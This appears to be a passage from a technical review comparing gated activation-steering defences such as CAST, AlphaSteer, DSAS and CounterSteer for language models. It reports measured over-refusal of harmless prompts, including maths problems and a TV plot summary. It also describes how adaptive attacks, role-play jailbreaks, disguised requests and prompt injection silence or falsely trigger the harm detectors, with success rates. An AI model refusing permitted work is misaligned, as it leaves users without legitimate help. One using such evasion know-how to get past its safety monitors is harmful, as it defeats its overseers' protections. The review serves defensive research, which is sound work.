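Here CAST's switch reduced protection by 18 points with almost no benefit. Always-on steering did much less damage than on the small models, probably because the chosen push had a weaker effect. The two graded methods gave stronger protection but caused many more refusals of harmless neighbours. On the small models, a gate greatly reduced the damage to harmless prompts, but that did not happen here.

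These scores come from WildGuard, an automated classifier of refusals. Three people checked 202 of its labels, and it agreed with their majority verdict 92.6% of the time. It missed 11 of the 78 responses that people counted as refusals, so the models may refuse harmless neighbours slightly more often than the tables show.

Small differences between methods are less reliable. When Canesse and colleagues had another language model write the neighbours, CAST's average on harmless neighbours fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and AlphaSteer's refusals of harmful prompts on Mistral rose from 73.2% to 82.6%, though the order of the overall averages stayed the same. The training and validation prompts came from the same families as the test prompts, so the benchmark measures a gate's precision only on familiar kinds of input.

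### Adaptive strength against a one-token push

A gate also has to outperform simpler ways of steering less. Zhu and Zhu tested one such method, which steers briefly, starting at the last prompt token.

They give a partial explanation of how one push can replace many. Later tokens read earlier ones through attention, so a push matters in proportion to the attention that its token receives. If attention itself stays the same, a push of strength λ at many positions has the same direct effect on an attention step as one push of strength

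β* = λ × (total attention to the steered tokens) / (attention to the one chosen token)

If the steered tokens receive 40% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 5%, a single push at the last prompt token has to be eight times as strong as the repeated push to produce the same attention output. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, by comparing single pushes of various strengths with a weak push at 128 positions. The strength predicted from the attention ratio came closest to reproducing the weak push's attention output. It isn't necessarily the best strength to use, because a single push that reproduces the effects of continuous steering can also reproduce its damage.

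The comparison with adaptive strengths used the same model and five tasks covering safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. No adaptive rule consistently beat the brief push on control and ability together. The one-token push usually preserved more ability, and the five-token push gave more control.

This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that a brief push matches the best gates. ACT was the only adaptive rule in the comparison that set its strength from the hidden state, and DSAS, AlphaSteer and CAST were not included. Zhu and Zhu also chose the layer and strength of the brief push on 50 tuning examples, but ran ACT with the constants from its original paper.

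ACT is also poorly suited to leaving harmless text alone, because it steers harder when the desired behaviour is absent. Exam questions are rarely very polite, so a politeness gate of this kind may steer them strongly. A gate that detects rudeness would be more likely to stay closed. It could also control whether the one-token push is applied at all, which would combine the two ways of steering less.

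### Settings fixed in advance

CAST's and AlphaSteer's results vary with who fits the method. CAST was among the best methods on Qwen 2.5 7B in the DSAS comparison and did the least damage to MMLU in PatchBench, but in the AlphaSteer comparison only always-on steering did worse on ordinary tasks. AlphaSteer preserved nearly all of the model's ability in its developers' tests but lost 7 points of MMLU on average in PatchBench. The comparisons differ in models and tasks, but also in calibration data, layers and thresholds, so a competing method's poor result may reflect how it was fitted more than how it was designed.

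Most of the other evidence is also limited by model size and automated scoring. Apart from Llama 4 Scout, the models in these gate comparisons have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Automated judges scored nearly all the behaviour. The DSAS and GAPS tests used a toxicity classifier, Sheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Zhu and Zhu used a small Gemini model. A method can score well by degrading the text in a way the judge doesn't detect, which is another reason to measure ability separately.

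A benchmark called FaithSteer-BENCH tests each steering method at one frozen setting, as someone using the method in practice would have to, to avoid choosing a strength after seeing the results. But it covers only always-on methods, which have no thresholds or probes to freeze.

A shared test of gated methods would have to fix the probe, threshold, layers and strength before running any test prompts. It would also need harmful, borderline and ordinary inputs in known proportions to measure false and missed triggers separately. In at least one part of the test, every gate should use the same steering vector.

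The most informative control to add would be a constant push with the same average strength as the gate. For example, if a gate averages 0.2 over all tokens, the control would push every token at 0.2. With average strength equal, any remaining advantage would come from where the gate pushes. The comparison should also include a one-token push, because it needs no probe and has already matched some adaptive rules.

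## Inputs unlike the calibration data, and models that change

A gate's settings come from a limited set of examples, and most tests use prompts that resemble those examples. In practice, a gate also has to handle inputs such as competition mathematics, Swahili and very long documents, and a developer may replace the model it runs on.

### Maths problems on the harmful side of the threshold

In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, all three models scored 0% on GSM8K and MATH with CAST, but solved most of the GSM8K problems without steering.

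In this comparison, CAST steered the model towards refusal when the cosine similarity between a prompt's activation and the condition vector fell below a threshold. Sheng and colleagues plotted the similarities for Llama and found that most of the maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Llama's score of zero suggests that nearly all of them did, because if five of the 100 GSM8K problems had not triggered the steering, Llama would probably have solved about four. The plot covers only Llama, so extending this explanation to Qwen and Gemma is an inference from their identical scores.

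With the same gate, Llama still answered 90% of the XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process, but it refused maths problems as simple as adding up a shopping bill. One possible reason is that the rule treats low similarity as a sign of harm, and maths problems may have had little in common with the harmless prompts used for calibration. Llama with CAST also refused to summarise the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*, then rambled about its refusal.

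Models steered with AlphaSteer kept nearly all of their maths ability in the same tests, but the method's benign calibration data included 900 problems from the MATH training set. The contrast would be weaker if AlphaSteer depended on those problems, so Sheng and colleagues refitted it without any maths-related data. Across three models and two maths tests, the largest loss was four points, for Qwen on GSM8K, and Llama did slightly better on MATH than before.

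This is because the other benign prompts already covered most of the directions that maths problems use. The protected directions accounted for 97% of the squared length of a maths activation with maths in the calibration data, and 92% without it. Removing maths therefore increased the unprotected part from about 17% to 28% of the activation's length, which allowed a stronger push but evidently not a damaging one. A narrower set of benign prompts does harm performance, as the earlier fall to 46% on GSM8K with 1,000 prompts showed. Variety in the calibration data seems to matter more than including every subject.

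This makes CAST's failure harder to excuse, but it doesn't show that on-off gates must fail on maths. CAST lost only 1.3 points on MMLU in PatchBench, where Canesse and colleagues fitted it differently. Refitting CAST with maths problems among its harmless examples would show whether a better threshold is enough to fix the failure.

### An English floor in 30 other languages

The floor for activation capping came from English conversations. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. They used another model to translate 30 role-playing instructions and 50 questions, then collected the answers in each language.

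The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Random variation explains little of this difference, because axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to the English axis tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web, averaging 0.85 for the group with the most text and 0.58 for the group with the least.

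A similarity of 0.378 is far higher than two random directions would give, but steering along the English axis is still an inefficient way to move an activation along the Swahili axis. Moving the activation one unit along the English axis moves it 0.38 units along the Swahili axis and 0.93 units at right angles to the Swahili axis.

The floor transferred to other languages even less well than the direction. For each language, Yoo and colleagues projected the model's average activation for ordinary answers onto the English axis and compared the result with the English floor, averaging over the eight layers that capping edits. The projection was above the floor for English and below it for all 30 other languages. Capping with English settings would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, and the correction would tend to be largest in the languages with the least web text. Because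 these are averages, some individual replies in each language may still be above the floor.

Yoo and colleagues did not measure how capping affects these replies. It may do little harm, since the floor also corrects many ordinary English replies without lowering benchmark scores. A larger correction might damage the text, or it might make the model safer in languages where it complies more readily with harmful requests. Comparing capped and uncapped answers in Swahili would show which effects occur.

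Constant steering was tested on 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, all wrapped in a translated role-play jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant cut clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting. The English axis worked almost as well as each language's own axis, which beat it by 1.8 percentage points at the weakest setting and had no statistically significant advantage at higher strengths. Constant steering has no floor, though, so these results don't show whether the English floor is set correctly for other languages.

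All these results rely on translations that nobody checked by hand and on a language model's judgments of role-playing and harmfulness. The trends in direction and position also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though they were weaker in Llama.

### Rankings that survive a model update

A direction can also remain useful after the model is replaced while its threshold becomes wrong. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of benign prompts would raise an alarm. They then replaced the model with an updated version and left the probes and thresholds unchanged. The alarms did not trigger steering, but an on-off steering gate makes the same threshold decision. Shire and Kim cite Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed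 the misuse probes already deployed in Gemini.

AUROC measures ranking, here as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. Over 16 updates and 18 test cases, it never changed by more than 0.0058. The false-alarm rate was much less stable. It at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in the other seven.

The two most extreme cases were both updates of Mistral 7B:

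| Update | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model v0.1 → its chat version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% |
| Chat version v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | down about 95% | 74% → 37% |

In the first case, a steering gate would have triggered on about 15 times as many harmless prompts as intended. In the second, it would have missed most harmful prompts. A developer who checked only the ranking would not have noticed either change.

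Eight of the ten cases with more false alarms came from the first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. The second group was mainly later updates to chat models, and the false-alarm rate changed by a factor of two or more in three of its nine cases. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also used different prompt formats.

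AUROC doesn't detect these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and about 15% of benign prompts exceed it. Because the harmful scores rise by the same amount, the order and the AUROC stay the same.

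Updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim model both effects by mapping each old benign score x to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. In the second group, which included other layers, the formula predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. It was less accurate in the 22 cases where the rate changed substantially, coming within that factor in 17. A prediction that used the change in mean but ignored the change in standard deviation did so in only nine of the 22.

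Fine-tuning for safety raised the false-alarm rate more than general fine-tuning did. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on Alpaca's everyday instructions. At the probe's chosen layer, safety training moved the average benign activation by 51 units, measured in standard deviations of the entries. Only 4% of that movement lay along the probe's direction, but that is still about 2 units, compared with 0.04 for Alpaca, and a shift of that size can be enough to make the threshold unreliable.

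According to Shire and Kim, earlier work by Duan found that fine-tuning often damages the ranking as well. Duan repaired every damaged case in one targeted set by mapping the new model's activations back towards the old ones. This kind of repair works less well for thresholds. In Shire and Kim's tests, it preserved the ranking, but one version left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

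A simpler repair is to run stored benign prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold. In the first group, this brought the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. The repair cannot restore lost detection, however. For the first Mistral update in the table, the repaired probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

For steering, resetting the threshold solves only part of the problem. The new model may also respond differently to the old steering vector, so steering could start when it should and still be too weak or too strong.

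### How a shifted reading changes the push

The effect on steering depends on how the gate turns its reading into a strength. Take the three tokens from the earlier example, with a threshold of 5 and a full push of 6, and suppose that an update adds 2 to every reading without changing how harmful the tokens are:

| Original reading | On-off gate | Sigmoid gate | Smallest edit to reach 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
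| 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 |
| 4.5 | 0 → 6 | 2.3 → 4.9 | 0 → 1.5 |
| 8 | 6 → 6 | 5.7 → 6.0 | 3 → 5 |

The on-off gate's total displacement doubles from 6 to 12 units because one harmless token crosses the threshold. The sigmoid spreads its extra displacement over all three tokens. The smallest edit still has the lowest total displacement, but that total has more than doubled.

A shift in the other direction is worse for safety. If the update subtracts 4 instead, the harmful token's reading is 4, and neither the on-off gate nor the smallest edit changes it. The sigmoid gate still pushes it by 1.6 units, so its protection weakens more gradually.

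### Longer prompts and different hardware

Thresholds can also fail when the inputs change but the model doesn't. Shire and Kim cite work by Luo and colleagues in which changes in the inputs worsened decisions at a fixed threshold more than they worsened the ranking.

Prompt length is one such shift. Shire and Kim's probe averages the activations of a prompt's tokens, so its score is the average of the token scores. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 8. The request scores 8 on its own, but inside a document with 4,950 ordinary tokens that each score 1, the average falls to 1.07 and the gate misses it.

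Scoring each token separately avoids this dilution but creates more opportunities for false triggers. With a false-trigger rate of 0.1% per token, a harmless document of 5,000 tokens would trigger the gate about five times. A single threshold therefore can't give short and long inputs the same error rate per document. A gate that reads only the last prompt token has neither problem in this form, but it works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token.

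Numerical variation was far less serious. Different processors round calculations differently, so the same model can produce slightly different activations on each. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of Nvidia processor, the V100 and the A100. The activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, yet the false-alarm rate at each layer changed by less than 0.3%. A prompt almost exactly on the threshold could still get a different decision, which is one small reason to use a graded gate.

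### When the reading means nothing

If an input is unusual enough, the reading of the model's internal state may carry no information about the property it is meant to measure. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that DSAS then degrades gracefully, because with a random probe it becomes ordinary always-on steering. Their experiment with noisy training data supports this for a probe that has learned nothing and scores every token near 0.5.

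A probe that has learned clear patterns has large weights, so on unfamiliar inputs the value that enters the sigmoid can be far from zero. If that value is around −4 for every token in an unfamiliar language, the gate applies about 2% of the steering push. If it is around +4, the gate applies about 98%. If it varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the average strength is still one half, but more than half of the tokens get less than 5% or more than 95% of the push.

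The claim therefore holds if the probe learned nothing, but not if it learned something irrelevant to the current input. The second case occurred with CAST on maths problems, where its readings put nearly all the problems on the same wrong side. Even the mild outcome, always-on steering, does the damage that the gate was supposed to prevent.

The other designs differ mainly in whether anything limits a wrong push:

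| Design | Reading far too high | Reading far too low |
|---|---|---|
| On-off gate that triggers on high readings | full push | no push |
| DSAS with a sigmoid | full push | almost no push |
| DSAS with a ReLU | no upper limit | no push |
| MERA | as large as the gap to the target | no push |
| Activation capping | no push | as large as the gap to the floor |
| AdaSteer | largest allowed push | smallest allowed push |
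| AlphaSteer and contextual gates | no upper limit | push in the opposite direction, without limit |

An on-off gate or a sigmoid can do no worse on a given token than always-on steering at full strength. A design with no limit on its strength can do worse, because a reading far outside the calibrated range produces an equally extreme strength. Designs that allow negative strengths add a safety risk, because a meaningless reading could make refusal less likely. Capping the strength and ruling out negative values would remove both risks, though contextual gates need negative strengths for some tasks.

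### Limiting where the activation lands

In-Distribution Steering (IDS), the method of Vogels and colleagues, limits the result of the edit instead of its size. It chooses the largest strength α that satisfies

d(h + αv)² ≤ ε²

The distance d is the Mahalanobis distance from examples of the wanted behaviour:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the compressed activation, μ is the average of the wanted examples, Σ describes how they vary, and ε is the distance within which 95% of them fall.

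Because d² is quadratic in α, the condition has the form aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, and IDS can solve it directly at each token:

α = [−b + √(b² − 4ac)] / 2a if b² ≥ 4ac

α = −b / 2a otherwise

The second line covers activations that no push along v can bring within the limit. IDS then moves them as close as it can.

For example, let the wanted region be a circle of radius 2 around the origin, and let v point right with length one. IDS pushes an activation at (−5, 1) by 6.7 units to (1.7, 1), just inside the edge. An activation at (−5, 6) is too high for any horizontal push to reach the circle, but IDS still pushes it by 5 units to (0, 6), three times the allowed distance from the centre. IDS therefore keeps ordinary edits within a familiar range but still steers unusual inputs.

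Vogels and colleagues kept only enough principal components to explain 40% of the variation, because distances become unreliable with too many dimensions. An activation can therefore be highly unusual in the discarded directions and still count as normal.

The limit works well on familiar inputs. In three open-ended writing tasks, IDS had the highest average score for changing behaviour on all six models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.64 with a perplexity of 4.6, while constant steering at strength 1 scored 0.33 with a perplexity of 4.1. MERA scored −0.06, and its text had partly collapsed, which raised its perplexity to 11.9. Vogels and colleagues did not test IDS on inputs outside the tasks they had fitted it for.

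Their version of MERA, however, accidentally tests a threshold outside its calibration data. They calibrated it on text-message spam, applied it to every other task, and replaced MERA's error probe with a difference-in-means vector. MERA normally chooses its target on the task at hand and applies no steering if nothing helps. The collapsed text and the earlier score of −0.83 are therefore weaker evidence against the original method than they first appear. They are better evidence that a target chosen on one task can be harmful on another.

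### Turning steering off far from the data

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, also use gating to check whether the calibration data are informative about the current prompt. Their method, COBRAS, multiplies its usual steering strength by a support gate that falls to zero on prompts far from those data.

The gate starts with the similarity between the prompt's activation x and each calibration example hᵢ:

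K(x, hᵢ) = exp(−angle(x, hᵢ)² / 2b)

This is 1 when the two point the same way and shrinks towards 0 as the angle between them grows, at a rate set by b. COBRAS adds up the similarities to the unwanted examples and, separately, to the wanted ones. Each example has its own weight, φ or ψ, which comes from an earlier step that matches the two sets to each other. The prompt's strangeness is

u(x) = −log[(Σ φⱼ K(x, hⱼ⁻)) × (Σ ψᵢ K(x, hᵢ⁺))]

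A high u means that few calibration examples are nearby. To turn this into a usable scale, COBRAS finds r(x), the fraction of reference prompts that are less strange than the current one, and sets

g(x) = min{1, (1 − r(x)) / (1 − p)}

With p = 0.9, a prompt stranger than 85% of the reference prompts gets full-strength steering, one stranger than 95% gets half strength, and one stranger than all of them gets none. COBRAS calculates this gate at the last prompt token and uses that value for the whole answer.

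The gate slightly weakens steering even on prompts from the calibrated task. If new prompts resemble the reference prompts, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average gate value is (1 + p)/2. With p = 0.9, the gate removes 5% of the push on average, all of it from the most unusual tenth of prompts.

Dalili and colleagues fitted COBRAS to make models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then tested three models on MMLU and GSM8K. Several other steering methods reduced the models' accuracy, especially on GSM8K, while COBRAS kept it close to that of the unsteered models. On Llama 3.1 8B, COBRAS preserved less of this accuracy without its support gate.

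They also added a simplified gate, based on the distance to the nearest unwanted examples, to four steering methods on Llama. With the gate, all four scored close to the unsteered model on GSM8K and MMLU. Their TruthfulQA scores, which combine truthfulness with informativeness, fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. COBRAS fell from 68.1% to 63.6%. The unsteered model scored 43.0%, so the gate removed a little under a fifth of COBRAS's improvement. That is a worthwhile trade-off when steering for truthfulness, because the user wants an unsteered answer to a maths problem. Such a gate might also have prevented CAST's failure.

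### What a closed gate leaves exposed

The same behaviour is much riskier in a defence against harmful requests. If an unusual request is harmful, the support gate leaves the model without any protection from steering. Dalili and colleagues used only harmless benchmarks as unfamiliar inputs, so their results show the gate's benefits but not which harmful requests it might let through.

Harmful requests are often unusual. FlipAttack disguises them by reversing characters or words, so the text is probably far from calibration prompts written in ordinary sentences. Unsteered Llama refused almost none of these requests. Sheng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer, which was fitted without examples of the attack, refused 84 to 100% of them, depending on the variant. AlphaSteer responds to any component that its benign examples lack, so a strange prompt can trigger it even if it resembles no known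 attack. However, the result was sensitive to the overall strength. Reducing the strength from 0.5 to 0.4 cut the refusal rate to 15% or less on three of the four variants.

AlphaSteer and the support gate thus risk opposite errors on unfamiliar inputs. AlphaSteer may refuse a harmless prompt because it is new, as its results with few benign examples showed, and a support gate may answer a harmful one for the same reason. The better choice depends on how many unfamiliar inputs are harmful and how much harm each error does. A user with a rare but innocent question would prefer the support gate, while someone trying to stop a model from giving bomb-making instructions might accept many unnecessary refusals.

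A support gate calibrated only on English prompts, for example, could turn steering off for Swahili prompts, where a model may already be easier to jailbreak. Without a support gate, steering could disturb ordinary Swahili conversations, as the English floor might. Calibrating on Swahili prompts would address both problems, but developers can't collect examples of every kind of input in advance.

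One compromise is to set a minimum steering strength, as Dr. No allows, at say 20% of the usual level. This minimum would have to stop a disguised harmful request without disrupting the model's answer to a maths problem. AlphaSteer loses protection sharply at slightly lower strengths, which suggests that such a setting may not always exist.

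## Inputs that silence or trigger the gate

With always-on steering, an attacker has to find a prompt that the model answers despite the steering. A gate gives the attacker another option, because a prompt that lowers the gate's reading of the model's internal state also weakens the steering. If an on-off gate stays off, the model runs without steering. Someone who wants to disrupt the model can instead trigger the gate with harmless text.

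Informative tests of a gate use adaptive attacks, which the attacker optimises with the defence in place. An attack designed for the undefended model isn't optimised to lower the gate's reading, so it may make the gate look safer than it is.

### How much of the push survives

The harmful token in the earlier example has a reading of 8, and the full push is 6. The table shows how much push remains if an attacker lowers that reading without making the request less harmful. The proportional gate is a simplified AlphaSteer whose push increases linearly with the reading.

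| Gate | Reading 8 | Reading 6 | Reading 4 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| On-off, threshold 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Smallest edit to reach 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A small drop in the signal doesn't affect the on-off gate, but steering stops completely once the signal falls to the threshold. The proportional gate weakens steering as soon as the signal drops, but it keeps the most steering strength after a large drop.

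A gradual loss of push can still mean a sudden loss of protection. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, varied the strength of a push towards refusal on two models and measured how often a simple jailbreak succeeded:

| Share of the chosen push | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 97 |
| A quarter | 7 | 98 |
| Half | 2 | 88 |
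| Three quarters | 1 | 39 |
| All | 1 | 15 |

On Llama, a quarter of the full steering strength provides most of the protection, but on Mistral even half provides little. A minimum strength of 20%, in case an input silences the gate, would probably help Llama but leave Mistral unprotected.

How far AlphaSteer's reading can fall before refusals drop depends on the attack. The amount of steering is the overall strength times the reading, so a 10% lower reading has the same direct effect as reducing the strength from 0.5 to 0.45. Sheng and colleagues found that this reduction in strength cut refusals of one FlipAttack variant from 84% to 18%. Against AdvPrompter, which produces jailbreaks in fluent language, AlphaSteer still refused 99% of prompts at a fifth of its usual strength.

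### When a low reading already meets the target

Some gates read and push along the same direction. An attacker can silence activation capping, for example, by raising the projection onto the Assistant Axis above the floor, but the activation is then already where capping would have put it. Similarly, the smallest edit in the first table applies no push at a reading of 4, which already meets the target of 5.

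CAST and AlphaSteer read the activation along one direction and push it along another. Suppose an attack lowers the harm reading from 8 to 4, below an on-off gate's threshold, without moving the activation along the refusal direction. The gate stays off even though the activation is no closer to refusal. Keeping this kind of gate off should therefore remove more protection than keeping off a gate that reads and pushes along the same direction.

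This is an inference from the formulas, not a test result. Meeting a target on one axis doesn't make an answer safe, because a model can stay in character as the Assistant and still give a harmful answer.

A direction that works for detection may also fail to steer the model. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the direction their detector used to recognise harm did not control refusal when they steered along it. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found two directions that separated attacks cleanly but did not steer the model.

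### An attack adapted to the push

Bosco and Srinivasan used an on-off gate. A linear probe estimates the probability of harm from the prompt, and if this exceeds one half, the gate steers the model towards refusal at constant strength throughout its answer. They built the gate to study how refusal works in different kinds of model, and they acknowledge that it protects no better than a fixed refusal message triggered by the same probe.

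On Mistral 7B, they first tested attacks optimised against the undefended model, then attacks optimised with the refusal push switched on. Two automated judges scored the answers to 100 harmful requests:

| Defence and attack | Llama Guard: success (%) | ShieldGemma: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, original attack | 41 | 16 |
| Gated push, original attack | 18 | 5 |
| Gated push, adapted attack | 44 | 12 |

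By Llama Guard's scores, the adapted attack removed the gate's whole benefit. Bosco and Srinivasan call Llama Guard's 44% figure an artefact, because the model can misclassify an answer as harmful when it merely opens agreeably. They trust ShieldGemma more here, whose scores show the gate losing almost two thirds of its benefit. But when two people checked a sample of answers from another model, Falcon-Mamba, their verdicts matched Llama Guard's better than ShieldGemma's, so the 44% may not be entirely an artefact.

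Three runs with 300 attacked prompts in total gave a clearer result. By ShieldGemma's scores, the original attack succeeded 17.7% of the time with no defence and 3.7% with the gate. The adapted attack succeeded 15.3% of the time with the gate, so most of the protection was gone. With the same steering push always on, it succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

The push still worked, but the gate no longer applied it fully. The adapted attack had lowered the detector's scores at some layers, so the gate pushed at fewer of them. Leaving the push on is impractical because the model then refused 69% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 11% with the gate.

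The search for this attack ran with the push always on and did not target the detector, so the lower scores were a side effect. An attack aimed at the detector might do more damage.

The same kind of test went much better on Falcon-Mamba 7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The detector triggered on all 100 adapted prompts, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, but it had succeeded only 15% of the time without a defence, so there was little to block. The main tests also covered only the first 64 tokens of each answer. With 256 tokens, the success rate of a simple jailbreak against the gated model rose from 5% to 17.5%, and most of the steered answers were incoherent.

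### A silenced detector and its repair

In another Falcon-Mamba test, Bosco and Srinivasan did target the detector. It had triggered on every harmful prompt but triggered on none of the attacked versions, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95%.

The threshold caused much of the problem. Harmful prompts typically scored 7.8 before the attack and −7.7 after it, while harmless prompts scored about −24. With the threshold at 0, the attacked prompts passed as harmless, although their scores were still far above the harmless range. When Bosco and Srinivasan reset the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger the gate, the detector again caught every attacked prompt.

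They also changed how the detector combines its token scores. To stop harmless text from diluting a harmful passage, the repaired detector gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

score = Σ wₜsₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(τsₜ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In the earlier example of a 50-token harmful request inside a long document, the plain average was far below the threshold of 5, but the weighted score with τ = 1 is 7.4.

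The repaired detector caught every attacked prompt, and a new search aimed at it failed after 200 rounds. These attacks left the harmful request unchanged, so the result does not show whether the detector would catch a reworded request.

A well-known role-play jailbreak can silence a gate without an optimised attack. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector triggered on every plain harmful request but on none placed inside the jailbreak. A detector trained on Llama and mapped onto RWKV-6 also missed the jailbreak requests, which suggests that the jailbreak changed the model's internal state and did not just exploit a quirk of one probe. Without a defence, 19% of the jailbreak requests got harmful answers. Steering regardless of the detector's output reduced that to 8%.

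### AlphaSteer's opposite result

Sheng and colleagues gave an adaptive attack full access to the steering method on Llama 3.1 8B. After 200 optimisation steps, the model refused 57.5% of the attacks with no defence, 79.5% with always-on steering, and 95.5% with AlphaSteer, which is gated.

They suggest that AlphaSteer slows the attacker's search by creating a more complex geometry. That explanation is doubtful, because the edit at each layer is λ(w · h)r, a simple linear function. The attack may instead have strengthened the push, because the test used GCG, whose unusual character strings may raise AlphaSteer's reading enough for its push to exceed the constant one. If so, an adaptive attack written in fluent language would be a harder test. AlphaSteer refused every AdvPrompter attack at its usual strength, but AdvPrompter had not adapted its attacks to AlphaSteer.

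The attack may also have been too weak. Every search stopped after 200 steps, while Bosco and Srinivasan ran theirs for 500. If the search made slower progress against AlphaSteer, as Sheng and colleagues report, the shorter limit favours AlphaSteer. The final loss, which the attacker tries to minimise, was 1.78 for AlphaSteer, 1.55 for always-on steering and 1.28 for no defence. The test covered one model, and the paper gives no sample size.

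The two papers' percentages are not comparable either. The 200-step attack got past the undefended Llama's refusals 42.5% of the time, while Bosco and Srinivasan's 500-step attack got no harmful answers from the same model. A more convincing test would run until the loss stopped falling, start from several points, and try to lower AlphaSteer's reading as well as get an answer.

### Always-on steering for tool output

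CounterSteer needs no detector because it steers only on tokens from tool output, which the software running the agent already labels. It protects AI agents from indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. Russinovich finds a direction associated with following such instructions and steers every tool-output token away from it by a fixed amount. No similar label separates a jailbreak typed by the user from the user's legitimate requests, so this solution does not carry over directly to refusal steering.

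Across five models, the agents kept 93 to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Against the same attacker, the strongest filter that preserved ordinary performance gave almost no protection.

An always-on push can still be too weak. For one class of attack, Russinovich found blandly worded injections that worked despite the fixed strength.

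CounterSteer also shows how to interpret failed attacks. Even with the exact steering vector, gradient-based attacks succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes. None of 2,052 attacks replayed from a human red-teaming dataset succeeded. Russinovich uses 95% confidence intervals to interpret such results, even when there are no successes. For 2 successes in 52, the interval runs from about 1% to 13%. For the replayed attacks, its upper end is only 0.2%, but the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to beat CounterSteer. A different search, which varied the wording of injections and saw only the model's output, succeeded on 3 of 18 samples. The low success rate of the gradient-based attacks was therefore weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

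### The blind-spot argument

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that a gate that decides whether to act by comparing a single layer's activation with a benign reference will inevitably miss any attack whose activation matches that reference. Checking every generated token does not help if each new activation also looks benign.

This is true almost by definition, and it shows very little about how hard such an attack is. For a linear gate on a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a zero reading fixes only one number at each steered layer and leaves 4,095 dimensions free. But an attacker can influence the activations only by choosing words, and those words must produce the zero reading while still conveying the harmful request. Only experiments can show how often this is possible.

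Mitra's own experiments cannot settle this, because in November 2026 Mitra added a note to the paper explaining that errors in the evaluation code left its empirical results unsupported. According to the note, the theoretical argument does not depend on those results. That is fair for the general statement, but the proof sketch also relies on the claim that one particular attack produces benign-looking activations, and the evidence for that came from the withdrawn experiments.

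As a remedy, Mitra proposes monitoring the model's state as it starts to answer. This gives the defender another chance to notice an attack, but the new detector will also miss any attack it classifies as benign.

### Setting off the gate on purpose

An attacker may want the model to refuse. For example, they could put alarming text in a document so that an assistant refuses to summarise it. The text does not have to be a harmful request, as long as the gate classifies it as one.

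Bosco and Srinivasan measured a related weakness by putting harmless but dangerous-sounding questions inside jailbreak wording. The table shows how often the detector triggered before and after they added such examples to its training data. Zamba2 combines attention with state-space layers, and they tested a detector at the output of each.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 78 | 0 |
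| Mistral 7B | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 |
| RWKV-6 | 0 | 0 |
| Zamba2, attention output | 100 | 0 |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 100 | 100 |

Most of the detectors had learned to recognise the jailbreak wording instead of the harmful request. The extra training corrected this everywhere except at Zamba2's state-space output, though the fix may not carry over to unfamiliar wording. On another set of harmless prompts, Falcon-Mamba refused 94% of those that triggered its gate by mistake.

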